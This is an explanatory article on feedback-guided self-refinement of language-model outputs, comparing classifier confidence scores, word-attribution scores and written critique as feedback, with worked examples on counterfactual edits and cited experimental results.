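# Feedback-guided self-refinement of language-model outputs: confidence scores, attribution scores and written critique

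## How a feedback and revision loop works

A large language model's first attempt at a task often has flaws that a second attempt could fix. Feedback-guided self-refinement is a family of methods for producing that second attempt. The model writes a draft, an evaluator judges it, the feedback goes into the model's prompt, and the model revises the draft. This cycle repeats until the draft passes or the model reaches the limit on attempts. Each round changes the model's prompt but not its parameters.

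Researchers have used such loops to revise computer programs, mathematical solutions, dialogue replies and summaries, and to remove offensive language. The feedback added to the prompt may be a number expressing how strongly a classifier favours its decision, a set of scores showing which words drove that decision, or criticism in ordinary language.

### The parts of the loop

The *generator* is the language model that writes and revises the *draft*. The *evaluator* judges the draft. It can be a classifier, a program that runs tests, a person, a second model, or the generator itself under a different prompt. The *feedback signal* is the information about the current draft that goes into the generator's next prompt. The *stopping rule* determines when the loop returns the current draft instead of revising it again. A *round* is one pass of feedback and revision.

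Write G for the generator, x_k for the draft after k rounds, f_k for the feedback signal in round k, and K for the largest number of rounds allowed. The loop is then:

```
x_0 = G(task)
for k = 1, 2, ..., K:
    if the evaluator accepts x_(k-1):  return x_(k-1)
    f_k = feedback on x_(k-1)
    x_k = G(task, x_(k-1), f_k)
return x_K
```

If the loop reaches its limit on rounds, it returns its last draft, even if that draft is poor. These limits tend to be small. *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) allowed five rounds in the main experiments with its system, iFlip, and *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) allowed at most four. Each round requires at least one more call to the generator, or two if the generator first writes a critique of its own draft.

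The prompt for round k can contain only the latest draft, as in the formula, or the whole history of drafts and feedback. Madaan and colleagues include the history so that the model can avoid repeating its mistakes. The loop also needs an evaluator to decide whether to stop and to produce f_k, but the same evaluator doesn't have to do both. In one version of iFlip, a classifier decides when to stop and the generator writes the feedback.

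### Classifiers and counterfactual edits

One example task is to change the film review "I didn't like the movie at all" as little as possible until a sentiment classifier labels it positive.

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of labels, here *positive* and *negative*. It computes a raw score, called a logit, for each label. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. If z_i is the logit for label i, its probability is

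p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

where the sum runs over all the labels. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the values add up to 1. Suppose the review gets a logit of 2.0 for negative and −0.5 for positive (all the classifier outputs in this example are invented). The exponentials are about 7.39 and 0.61, so the probabilities are about 0.92 and 0.08. The classifier predicts the label with the highest probability, and that highest probability is its confidence score, here 0.92. With two labels, an edit succeeds once it pushes the probability of *positive* above 0.5. With four labels the picture is murkier: a confidence of 0.6 in one wrong label leaves 0.4 for the other three, and the number alone does not show how much of that belongs to the target.

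An edit of this kind is a *counterfactual edit*, a small change to a text that makes a classifier give it a different label. If the classifier M gives the original text x the label y, the editor picks a different target label y′ and looks for a text x′ that is close to x and for which M(x′) = y′. These two requirements are in tension. "A masterpiece from start to finish" would very likely get the positive label, but it has almost nothing to do with the original review.

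Success here depends on the classifier's predicted label, which may differ from the one a human reader would choose. In their user study instructions, Wang and colleagues give the example of a business story edited to read "The company reported lower profits this sports quarter". In the example, the classifier changes the story's label from Business to Sports, although the story is still about a company's profits. They suggest a score of 1 or 2 out of 6 for how well such an edit justifies its new label.

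Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation*, list the main reasons for making these edits. They help to explain a classifier, because its decision depended on the words that had to change. They can expose unfairness, for instance if swapping one name for another changes the label. They can also serve as extra training data, because a classifier trained on two nearly identical reviews with opposite labels has to learn from the few words that differ. The odd "sports quarter" edit is arguably a good explanation, since it reveals a weakness in the classifier, but it would mislead the classifier if used as a training example with the label Sports.

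Adding counterfactual edits to training data can have a large effect on a classifier's accuracy. Wang and colleagues trained a sentiment classifier on IMDb film reviews. It got 77.9% accuracy on ordinary test reviews but 50.1%, about chance, on human-made counterfactual versions. When they added human-made counterfactual edits to the training set, these figures rose to 92.7% and 91.3%. Extra data alone probably does not explain the gains, because adding edits from an earlier automatic method, CGG, cut accuracy on ordinary reviews to 61.4%.

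Looser edits can also be better for training than minimal ones. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) argued in *NeuroCounterfactuals* that minimal edits produce simplistic changes. They generated looser rewrites that still resembled the originals, and training with these improved sentiment classifiers both on the kind of text they had trained on and on other kinds. In some settings, the rewrites improved classifiers more than human edits did.

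### What each signal adds to a failed draft

Suppose the generator's first draft, x_0, is "I didn't like the movie at first". A person would infer that the reviewer came to like the film, but the classifier predicts negative with a confidence of 0.81, so the draft fails and the loop needs a feedback signal. The messages below are illustrations. Wang and colleagues wrote their published confidence and attribution templates for a draft that already has the target label, where the generator's task is to reduce its edits.

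With a **confidence score**, the next prompt might include "The classifier predicts *negative* with 81% confidence. The target is *positive*." The classifier gave the original review a 92% confidence of being negative, so the draft has moved toward the target, but the generator can use that comparison only if its prompt also includes the earlier figure. The message doesn't identify which words led to the negative prediction.

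**Attribution scores** estimate how much each word contributed to the prediction. Here "didn't" might get +0.60, "first" +0.05 and "like" −0.20, where a plus sign means the word pushed the prediction towards *negative*. The message to the generator could be as short as "The word that contributed most to the negative prediction is *didn't*." This gives the generator a place to edit and leaves the choice of replacement open.

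A **written critique** might read: "'At first' only hints at a change of mind, and the negation is still there. Replace 'didn't like' with 'liked'." It gives a location, a reason and an instruction, but it may be wrong about the classifier. iFlip gets such a critique by prompting the generator to analyse its own draft and suggest improvements, then prompts it again to apply them.

Any of these messages could plausibly lead to x_1 = "I liked the movie at first". The classifier now predicts positive, so the loop stops after one round. A human reader would suspect that the film got worse, but the stopping rule depends only on the classifier's prediction.

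### Origins

The loop took its present shape between 2022 and 2023, with models that are now long out of date. Welleck, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Sequences by Learning to [Self-]Correct*, left the generator unchanged and trained a separate model, the corrector, to revise its drafts. They built training pairs (y, y′) in which the second text scored higher than the first on some measure v, and sampled each pair with a weight proportional to exp(α·(v(y′) − v(y)) + β·s(y, y′)), where s measures how similar the two texts are. The corrector therefore learned to improve a draft without changing it much. The loop stopped after a fixed number of corrections or when the text reached a target score. With GPT-Neo, a small model, as both generator and corrector, a single correction raised accuracy on a set of grade-school mathematics problems from 8.6% to 21.3%.

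Welleck and colleagues also tested whether giving the corrector a sentence of feedback on the draft helps. In an experiment on toxic language, the generator alone had a 52% chance of producing at least one toxic text in 25 attempts. The corrector reduced this to 2.6%, or to 2.0% when each round's prompt named the worst aspect of the draft, such as profanity. This further gain is small, and unlike the plain corrector, it required a call to an outside toxicity scorer in every round. Feedback helped more in their arithmetic experiment, raising the score from 74.3% to 81.8%, but the model that wrote the feedback could see the correct solution.

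Self-Refine removed the training step in 2023 by prompting a single model to draft, criticise and revise. That August, *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (Pan, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) surveyed the many correction methods that already existed. It distinguished correction during training, correction during generation, and *post-hoc* correction of a finished draft, which is the kind described here.

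### Feedback from inside and outside the generator

Pan and colleagues also sorted feedback by source and format. Self-feedback comes from the model that generated the output. External feedback comes from another trained model, a tool such as a code interpreter, a knowledge source such as Wikipedia, or an evaluation metric. Most of the systems they reviewed used either a single number or natural language as the format. They judged numbers easy to build into a system but said they often carry too little detail to guide a correction. Attribution scores fit this scheme awkwardly because they are numbers attached to particular words.

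Feedback can come from the model itself or from an external source, and either kind can be written or numeric. For example, a compiler's error message is written feedback from an external source, while a model's rating of its own answer as 7 out of 10 is numeric feedback that contains no information from outside the model.

The source of the feedback matters because of a question central to *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023): if a model can correct its answer, why did it not give the correct answer to begin with? The paper calls it *intrinsic self-correction* when a model revises using only its own capabilities, without external feedback. One possible answer is that spotting an error is easier than avoiding it, which *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) identifies as the hypothesis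 behind the simplest self-correction methods. This may be true for some tasks but not others. External feedback mostly resolves the question, because the second attempt can use something the first attempt lacked.

By this test, the classifier's confidence of 81% in the film-review example is new information, because it comes from a different model and the generator could not have found it by rereading the draft. The same is true of the attribution scores, provided they measure the classifier's behaviour accurately. The critique adds no measurement. In iFlip, the prompt that asks for it contains the original text with its original label, the current draft and the target label, but no classifier score for the draft. The generator's comments about "at first" are therefore its own guess at how a sentiment classifier behaves, though the guess may be good, since a large model has a great deal of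 knowledge about sentiment.

The model does get a little outside information, because the classifier decides whether there will be another round, and a request for one is a sign that the draft failed. iFlip with written critique is therefore not intrinsic self-correction in the strict sense. Huang and colleagues make the same distinction. They treat a loop that checks answers against the correct ones to decide when to stop as using outside help, and in their intrinsic setting the model has to decide for itself whether to keep its answer.

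External feedback makes it harder to tell how much the revising itself contributed. Kamoi and colleagues ask whether the first draft was the best that the system could have produced with the information available to it. A loop that uses a search engine only for corrections fails this test, because the generator could have searched before writing anything. A loop that uses a code interpreter passes, because there is nothing to run until a program exists. The classifier's verdict on a draft also requires a draft. Attribution scores for the original review, however, are available before drafting starts, and CGG puts the top quarter of the words by attribution into its only prompt. If a loop withholds such scores until the first revision, including them in the first prompt might have produced some of its improvement over x_0 without any loop.

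## Confidence scores as feedback

The confidence score in the film-review example comes from the classifier. Research on self-correction also uses "confidence" for two other things, and readers can easily mistake evidence about one for evidence about another.

### Three meanings of confidence

*Classifier confidence* is the evaluator's probability for the label it predicts, such as 0.81 for *negative*.

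*Generator confidence* is how sure the language model is of its own answer. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) estimated it for multiple-choice questions from the probabilities that the model gave to the options. For free text, the paper used *semantic uncertainty*, which measures variation in meaning and ignores variation in wording, such as whether the model writes "great" or "excellent". Other researchers sample several answers and count how many agree, or ask the model to rate its confidence out of 100. Such a rating is generated text, so it may not match the model's internal probabilities.

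When Wang and colleagues introduce confidence feedback for iFlip, they cite work that divides self-correction into "confidence", the ability to retain correct answers, and "critique", the ability to revise wrong ones. Confidence in this sense is the share of correct answers that survive revision across many questions, whereas iFlip's prompt contains the classifier's highest probability for a single draft. The cited work therefore gives little reason to expect the signal to help. It may still help, and in Wang and colleagues' comparison it came second among the individual signals, behind written critique.

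### What a falling probability shows

Suppose the generator makes three attempts to turn a negative review positive, and all three fail. The classifier outputs are again invented.

| Draft | Probability of *negative* | Log-odds | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 3.89 | negative |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.90 | negative |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.20 | negative |

A pass/fail signal would be the same after each attempt. In *Feedback Friction* (2025), a study of how well models incorporate corrections, the simplest feedback is such a signal, the sentence "The answer is wrong!" The probability also shows that the edits are having an effect and that the third draft is close to the 0.5 boundary.

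The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). With two labels, this equals the difference between the two logits, because the softmax denominators cancel, and the predicted label changes when the difference crosses zero. The first revision lowered the log-odds by 2.99 and the second by 0.69. The corresponding drops in probability, 0.27 and 0.16, understate how much more the first revision achieved.

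The distortion is worse near 1. An edit that lowers the classifier's probability from 0.998 to 0.98 reduces the log-odds by 2.32, over three times as much as the step from 0.71 to 0.55. A prompt that rounds to whole percentages would show only a change from 100% to 98%. Reporting probabilities can therefore hide real progress on texts that the classifier classifies with high confidence.

The generator in iFlip may not be given the trend in confidence scores. Under Wang and colleagues' definition of a revision, the prompt includes the latest draft and its feedback but no earlier drafts or feedback, so it would contain the score of 0.55 but not the 0.98 and 0.71 that came before.

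With more than two labels, the label with the highest probability can change between rounds. If the target is Sports, a news story's top label might go from Business at 0.90 to Sci/Tech at 0.60 and then Sci/Tech at 0.85, and none of these figures is the probability of Sports. Reporting the target label's probability would avoid this problem.

Confidence scores don't indicate which words the generator should change, or how. If it deleted "at all" and softened "didn't like" in the same revision, the fall from 0.98 to 0.71 doesn't show how much each edit contributed.

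### Scores and directions

Nie, Kolobov and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Directional Feedback for LLM-based Optimizers*, distinguish between directional and non-directional feedback. A customer who says the coffee is too hot gives *directional* feedback, because the complaint implies a change. A customer who says the temperature is not quite right gives *non-directional* feedback, because the barista knows what to adjust but not which way. A rating of 4 out of 10 leaves open whether the problem is the temperature, the sweetness or the roast. A confidence score is like the rating in that it shows neither what to change nor which way to change it. Attribution scores are closer to the comment that the temperature is not quite right, and a written critique can supply a direction.

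In 2023, Nie and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to find the pair of numbers that minimised a hidden function, in at most ten steps. After each guess, they gave the model the function's value. In some runs they also gave it the gradient, which is the direction and steepness of change, and in others they told it only which of the two numbers to change. With values alone, GPT-4 could move gradually towards the minimum by comparing its earlier guesses, while GPT-3.5 often failed. Both models searched better with the extra feedback, and GPT-4 could use less informative feedback than GPT-3.5 could.

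A model can in principle use scores to infer which way to change its answer. If raising the first input from 1 to 2 lowers the output from 10 to 7, the slope is about −3, and a further increase may lower it more. Nie and colleagues tested this by prompting a model to study past guesses and results and suggest what to change. Its suggestions worked better than the values alone, though not as well as the true gradient. This is harder with text, because two drafts of a review can differ in many words, and there is no obvious way to extend a change from "didn't like" to "liked".

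### Whether models use the numbers

Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reward Is Enough* that a model can improve its answers using numerical scores alone. Their prompt contains the model's earlier attempts, each with a score labelled "Reward", and no written criticism. On Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, GPT-4.1 solved 90% of 100 puzzles within 50 attempts. It solved 47% with Self-Refine, which relies on written critique, and 49% when the best of its independent attempts was selected. GPT-4.1 also produced the scores, under a different prompt.

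However, these scores were more informative than a single confidence score. GPT-4.1 rated each step of a solution from 0 to 3 according to whether 24 was still reachable, so a drop from 3 to 0 shows where the attempt went wrong. The prompt also alternated between asking for a response unlike any earlier one and asking for the best response in light of the high-scoring ones. The request for variety can't explain the whole gain, because the model did much worse when given that request without scores.

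The advantage of confidence scores over written critique was less clear on mathematics. With Qwen3-32B on AIME, an American competition, Song and colleagues report 46.7% accuracy with confidence scores and 43.3% with Self-Refine, a difference of about one problem in 30. With the model's thinking mode on, Self-Refine was ahead by the same margin, 83.3% to 80.0%.

Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, took a more direct approach by falsifying the scores. They had Qwen-3.5-9B attempt programming problems and tasks in a text-based science game, with earlier attempts and their scores in the prompt. In some runs they reversed the scores, so the best attempts appeared to be the worst. In others they used random scores or none. All these versions beat sampling with no earlier attempts in the prompt. Random or missing scores worked about as well as true ones,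 and reversed scores were only slightly worse on the programming problems.

They then gave six models the same five earlier attempts at each programming problem and varied only the scores. True scores beat random scores, reversed scores and sampling with no attempts shown in only 14 of the 360 combinations of model and problem. In 133, the earlier attempts helped but true scores had no such advantage over random and reversed scores, and in 213 there was no improvement. The count of 14 may be somewhat low, because a tie counts as insensitivity to the scores and ties are likely on problems a model always solves.

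Models seem to respond to confidence scores. Kwon and colleagues measured how often Qwen-3.5-9B reproduced the best earlier attempt. The rate was 1.8% of outputs with no scores, 3.0% with true scores, and 1.6% when that attempt carried the worst score. Both shifts are in the expected direction, but moving the same attempt to the end of the prompt raised the rate to 13.2%. In a refinement loop, the order of the drafts may therefore matter more than their scores.

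The two sets of results conflict, and the choice of models is one plausible reason. Kwon and colleagues tested open models of 4 to 9 billion parameters and mid-range commercial ones, but not very large models, which may make better use of scores. Even so, their experiment shows that improvement after numerical feedback is weak evidence that the number caused it, because asking the model to try again with the old draft in view could be enough. Wang and colleagues compared confidence feedback with no feedback but did not test false confidence scores, which would have been a more informative control.

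Comparisons between numeric and written feedback are incomplete. In *Feedback as an Interface*, Liu, Tomori and colleagues (2026) gave translation models a score from 0 to 100 with a written comment, and varied the comment while keeping the score fixed. The original translations averaged 83.46 on an automatic quality measure. Revised translations averaged 83.30 when the comment was brief and 80.67 when it was detailed. The comment must account for the gap between the revisions, and even the brief comments do not seem to have helped overall. The experiment did not test the score alone, so it cannot show whether that would have worked better or worse than adding either kind of comment.

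Some evidence also comes from training, where feedback changes the model's parameters. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) reports that a method using written feedback outperformed the same method with only right-or-wrong signals. A graded score might fall anywhere between these two kinds of feedback in usefulness.

### Revising only when confidence is low

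Confidence can also control the loop without appearing in the prompt at all. The simplest rule is to revise an answer if the generator's confidence in it is below a threshold, and otherwise to return it unchanged. Let u be the share of answers below the threshold, a the accuracy of the answers above it, and r the accuracy of the low-confidence answers after revision. The overall accuracy is then

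A = (1 − u) · a + u · r

This rule beats revising everything whenever revision would do more harm than good to the high-confidence answers.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Matters*, found that pattern with a GPT-3.5 model on 100 grade-school mathematics questions. They called an answer confident if the model gave it consistently over repeated runs. They then told the model that its answer had problems and asked it to find and fix them.

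| Group | Questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 87 | 82.75% | 77.35% |
| Unconfident | 13 | 27.69% | 39.23% |
| All | 100 | 75.60% | 72.40% |

Revising every answer lowered accuracy by 3.2 points. Revising only the unconfident ones gives 0.87 × 82.75 + 0.13 × 39.23, or 77.09%, a gain of about 1.5 points. Revision probably harmed confident answers more than it would have with a neutral prompt, because the model was told there were problems even when its answer was right.

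Li and colleagues also proposed "If-or-Else" prompting, a version that needs no separate measurement. It tells the model, "If you are very confident about your answer, maintain it. Otherwise, update your answer." If the answer changes, a further prompt asks the model to choose the better of the two. Across five sets of questions, the full procedure raised GPT-4's average accuracy from 85.1% to 86.9%, while a prompt to look for problems lowered it to 82.5%. Mistral-Medium's accuracy rose from 74.8% to 75.3% with the full procedure and fell to 57.7% with the prompt to look for problems. Most of the benefit came from avoiding damage, and the improvement over not revising was small. These models are now several generations old.

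A more recent system, CyberCorrect, uses confidence to decide both whether and where to revise. Wu, Liu and Shu (2026), in *CyberCorrect*, asked GPT-4 to rate its confidence in each step of its reasoning from 0 to 100, and flagged steps below 40. They combined this with two other checks: the agreement among five sampled answers, and the model's own verdict on whether each step follows from the one before. The severity score is

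s = 0.4 · d + 0.35 · (1 − c/100) + 0.25 · e

Here d is the share of samples that disagree with the most common answer, c is the lowest confidence rating of any step, and e is 1 if any step fails the logic check and 0 otherwise. The system treats the answer as faulty when s is above 0.3.

In one example, a shop takes 20% off a price and then another 15% off the reduced price. GPT-4 adds the two percentages and answers 35%. Two of the five samples disagree, the lowest confidence rating is 35, and the logic check fails, so s = 0.16 + 0.23 + 0.25 = 0.64. The system then prompts the model to redo the second step with the multiplication written out, and the model reaches the correct answer of 32%.

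The weights limit the effect of stated confidence alone. If all five samples agree and the logic check passes, the confidence term exceeds 0.3 only when some step is rated 14 or lower, so the rating of 35 in the example would not be enough.

Wu and colleagues report 79.8% accuracy on 440 reasoning tasks, against 58.4% without correction. Removing stated confidence lowered accuracy by 3.5 points, to 76.3%. Changing the threshold had an effect of similar size, with accuracy at 77.5% for a threshold of 0.2, 78.4% for 0.4 and 75.9% for 0.5. However, 360 of the 440 tasks came from a set designed to contain a specific error, which gives an advantage to a system that revises readily. The best threshold would probably be higher where most first answers are right.

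The same approach could work on individual tokens (words or parts of words). A language model computes a probability for each token it writes, so a loop could mark the least probable tokens and prompt the model to revise only those. But a token can be improbable simply because there were many good ways to continue the sentence. A low probability for "superb" in a film review doesn't indicate an error, though a low probability for a digit in a sum might.

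### Calibration and confident mistakes

Confidence scores are *calibrated* if they match how often the model's answers are correct. For example, about 80% of the answers given 80% confidence should be correct. If fewer are, the model is overconfident.

A threshold rule can tolerate some overconfidence. Suppose a model states 90% confidence on questions where it is right 70% of the time, and 80% where it is right half the time. Both figures are too high, but a threshold of 85% still separates the better answers from the worse ones. A threshold only helps if wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than right ones.

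In Li and colleagues' results, confident mistakes limited how much revision could help. Of the 87 confident answers, about 15 were wrong on average, compared with about 9 of the 13 unconfident ones. The rule therefore skipped roughly 60% of the errors. Even if revision had corrected every wrong unconfident answer, accuracy could not have risen above 85%.

The same problem can be more severe in newer models. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, showed six models three handwritten exam answers about happiness and asked which was written by a boy of 17, which by a woman of 28 and which by a man of 45. Random guessing would get a third of the matches right.

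| Model | Accuracy | Mean stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% |

A threshold of 70%, applied to these averages, would send Claude Fable 5's mostly correct answers for revision and accept DeepSeek V4's mostly wrong ones. A threshold would also work poorly within most of the models, because Lee found that for five of the six, stated confidence was either unrelated to correctness or higher on wrong answers. The test is deliberately unusual, with only three texts and a teenager who writes more formally than the adults, so it can't show how common the problem is. But a correction loop would be most valuable in cases like this, where the models make a systematic mistake without reporting lower confidence.

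Calibration matters less when the confidence score comes from a classifier and the task is a counterfactual edit. The edit is meant to change the classifier's prediction, so a probability of 0.98 is useful information about the classifier even if its predictions at that level are right only 80% of the time. The same score would be misleading if a refinement loop used it as the probability that a label is correct.

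Repeated revision can also raise the generator's confidence without improving its output. In tests of a 7-billion-parameter model on social bias and toxic language, Liu, Mao and colleagues found that uncertainty kept falling over successive rounds of self-correction. Quality improved too, but it levelled off before uncertainty reached its lowest point. A rule that continues revision until confidence is high would have counted the later rounds as progress.

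## Attribution scores as feedback

Unlike a confidence score, attribution scores can show which words weaken a draft. But a word's "contribution" to a label has several reasonable definitions, and they can give different scores for the same word.

### Scores from gradients

Before a neural classifier processes a token, it converts the token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The gradient of a label's logit with respect to an embedding shows how the logit would respond to a very small change in those numbers. If e_i is the embedding of token i and z is the logit, *gradient times input* gives the token the score

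a_i = e_i · ∂z/∂e_i

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. This is cheap, because one backward pass through the network produces the gradients for every token. A simpler variant, the saliency map, keeps only the size of the gradient, so its scores have no sign.

Gradients describe tiny changes, while an editor deletes or replaces whole words. A word can be crucial and still have a small gradient if the classifier's output has levelled off near the text. *Integrated gradients* reduces this problem by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a neutral baseline, e′, to the real embeddings, e:

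a_i = (e_i − e′_i) · ∫₀¹ g_i(e′ + t(e − e′)) dt

Here g_i is the gradient for token i, and t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the text. The scores add up to the difference between the text's logit and the baseline's. In practice, a program approximates the integral with many small steps, which makes the method much slower. The scores also depend on the choice of baseline.

### Scores from deleting words

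Two other methods, LIME and SHAP, can work without access to the classifier's internals. They delete words and observe what happens to its output.

LIME deletes many random sets of words and fits a simple linear model to the results. Let m_i be 1 if a version of the text keeps word i and 0 if it doesn't. LIME chooses the scores a_i that minimise

Σ_m π(m) · (f(m) − a_0 − Σ_i a_i m_i)²

where f(m) is the classifier's output on the words that remain, a_0 is a constant, and the weight π(m) is larger for versions closer to the original.

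SHAP estimates Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Here the players are the n words, and v(S) is the classifier's output when only the words in the set S are present. The score for word i is

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other words. This amounts to adding the words in a random order and averaging the effect of word i at the moment it arrives.

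Take the two-word review "not good", and let positive values of v favour the label *positive*. Suppose v is 0 with no words, −0.1 for "not" alone, 0.6 for "good" alone and −0.5 for "not good". There are two possible orders:

| Order | Effect of "not" | Effect of "good" |
|---|---|---|
| "not" arrives first | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| "good" arrives first | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −0.6 | 0.1 |

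The two scores add up to −0.5, the value of the whole text. They identify "not" as the word to edit but don't show what to write instead. Deleting it would work, since "good" alone has a value of 0.6, but that value isn't among the scores. Replacing "not" with "never" would probably achieve nothing, even though it changes the highest-scoring word.

Even the sign of a score can depend on the method. The *leave-one-out* method, which deletes one word at a time from the full text, gives "good" a score of −0.4 because the word makes the review more negative when it is next to "not". LIME can produce either sign. It matches the Shapley values if it weights all four versions of the text equally, and it matches leave-one-out if it gives the empty text no weight.

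Exact Shapley values are rarely practical. A text of 20 words has over a million subsets, so SHAP uses approximations.

### Relevance propagation and contrasts

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the logit and works backwards through the network. At each step it divides a unit's relevance among the units that fed into it:

R_j = Σ_i R_(i←j), and then R_i = Σ_j R_(i←j)

The process ends at the input tokens. AttnLRP adapts the rules to transformers, the type of network used in current language models. It needs only one backward pass, using a modified form of gradient times input, as Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*.

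Tan and colleagues used AttnLRP to study why language models choose a wrong token over a correct one. They attributed the difference between the two tokens' logits, so anything supporting both tokens equally cancels out. The attributions were informative for some failures but not others.

The same idea suits counterfactual edits, where the question is why the classifier predicts one label rather than the target. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, illustrate this with the question "Where can you find a clean pillow case that is not in use?" and the answer "the drawer". The words "not in use" explain why the answer isn't "on the bed", while "clean" explains why it isn't "in the laundry hamper". A single set of scores for "the drawer" would mix the two reasons. The problem is smaller with only two labels, since evidence against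 one is evidence for the other.

### From scores to a prompt

Attribution methods score tokens, but a prompt needs words. Wang and Atanasova (2025), in *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, add up the scores of the tokens in each word. Their model's answer can also have several tokens, so they sum over those too:

score(w) = Σ_(i in w) Σ_j |a_ij|

where a_ij is the contribution of input token i to answer token j. They then put the five highest-scoring words into the prompt.

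Taking absolute values before summing stops positive and negative contributions from cancelling. Suppose a tokenizer splits "unwatchable" into "un", "watch" and "able", with scores of 0.30, −0.25 and 0.05. The plain sum is 0.10, which might keep the word off the list, while the sum of absolute values is 0.60. However, the list no longer separates words that support the prediction from words that oppose it. Summing also favours words with many tokens.

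CGG, the method from Nguyen, Seifert and Schlötterer (2025), *Guiding LLMs to Generate High-Fidelity and High-Quality Counterfactual Explanations for Text Classification*, selects words by the size of their gradients. In a sample prompt, the classifier has labelled a mocking review of a horror film *positive*, and the target is *negative*. The prompt lists 50 entries and requires the model to change them all while keeping its edits minimal. The list includes "half", "plants" and "like", but also "worst", "idiotic" and "terrible", which presumably favour *negative* already. A model that followed the prompt might well move the review away from the target.

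### MiCE and TIGTEC

Attribution scores guided automatic editing before they appeared in prompts. In MiCE, the classifier's gradients determine which words to mask, and a smaller language model, T5, fills the gaps. Ross and colleagues first trained T5 to restore masked words given the text's label. During editing, they gave it the target label instead, so that it would fill the gaps with words that fit that label. The search masks different shares of the text, up to 55%, and samples 15 versions for each. It keeps the three most promising candidates for the next round and stops as soon as an edit changes the classifier's prediction, or after three rounds.

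Ross and colleagues also ran the system with randomly chosen masks, on film reviews (IMDb), discussion posts on six topics (Newsgroups) and multiple-choice reading questions (RACE):

| Task | Label-flip rate, gradient masks | Label-flip rate, random masks | Edit size, gradient masks | Edit size, random masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 100% | 100% | 17.3% | 25.7% |
| Newsgroups | 99.2% | 96.8% | 26.1% | 37.8% |
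| RACE | 91.5% | 79.9% | 33.1% | 44.0% |

Edit size is the number of word changes divided by the original length. On IMDb, the gradients affected how much of the review the edit changed, but not whether the edit worked.

Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2023) found much the same with *TIGTEC*, which replaces important tokens a few at a time. It ranks each candidate x′ by the cost

cost = −(p(target | x′) − α · d(x′, x))

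where d is the distance in meaning from the original text x, and α sets how much that distance matters. TIGTEC accepts a candidate if the classifier predicts the target with a probability at least a set margin above chance, for example 0.65 with two labels and a margin of 0.15. Attribution therefore decides where to edit, while the classifier's probability decides which edits to keep.

When TIGTEC chose tokens at random, it succeeded on 92.0% of texts and changed 9.4% of the words. With SHAP scores, it succeeded on 95.6% and changed 4.4%. With scores from the classifier's attention weights, which take almost no extra computation, it succeeded on 96.2% and changed 4.2%. The evidence for smaller edits is strong, but the differences in success rate are only weakly significant. Earlier edits may change which words matter, but recomputing the scores after every edit did not significantly improve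 the success rate.

Both systems could try many candidates, which probably explains why random targeting did so well. They could change only the words they had masked, whereas a large language model with a word list in its prompt may rewrite the whole sentence.

### Word lists in prompts: CGG, ZeroCF and FitCF

McAleese and Keane (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, tested five methods on one classifier. Established methods that use the classifier's internals to substitute words were effective at changing its prediction. Large language models wrote more natural edits, but these often failed to change the prediction. McAleese and Keane recommended combining the two approaches. A simple way to do this is to put attribution scores in the language model's prompt.

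Nguyen and colleagues tested CGG on IMDb and on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs, each with a premise and a hypothesis. The classifier decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). They compared the word list with an ordinary prompt and with a selection method, which on SNLI generates ten edits and returns the smallest one that changes the classifier's label.

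| Generator | IMDb, ordinary prompt | IMDb, word list | SNLI, ordinary prompt | SNLI, word list | SNLI, selection | SNLI, word list and selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 78% | 86% | 41% | 40% | 70% | 65% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 93% | 94% | 45% | 40% | 84% | 73% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 94% | 97% | 50% | 44% | 75% | 63% |

The word list raised the label-flip rate on film reviews but lowered it on sentence pairs. Adding the list to the selection method on SNLI also made that method worse. Selection has the advantage of ten attempts, but that can't explain why the list made results worse.

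The models did follow the list. On SNLI, they changed 70–75% of the listed words, compared with at most 40% under the ordinary prompt. In the failures that Nguyen and colleagues show, the models deleted the important words or swapped them for near-synonyms, such as "stands" for "standing" or "glance" for "look". A word can also matter for the current label without being useful for reaching the target label. These models are fairly weak by current standards, and a stronger one would probably choose better replacements.

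Nguyen and colleagues also trained a classifier on IMDb with the labels swapped, so that it tended to label good reviews negative. With the word list alone, label-flip rates were only 16–38%, even though the prompt included an example with the classifier's own labels. The models seemed to rely on the sentiment associations they had already learned. An unsigned word list can't correct this because it doesn't show which label each word supports. If "boring" is on the list and the target is *negative*, a generator may write "dreadful", which this classifier counts as evidence for *positive*. With selection alone, the rates were 44–79%, because the classifier's output determined which text was kept.

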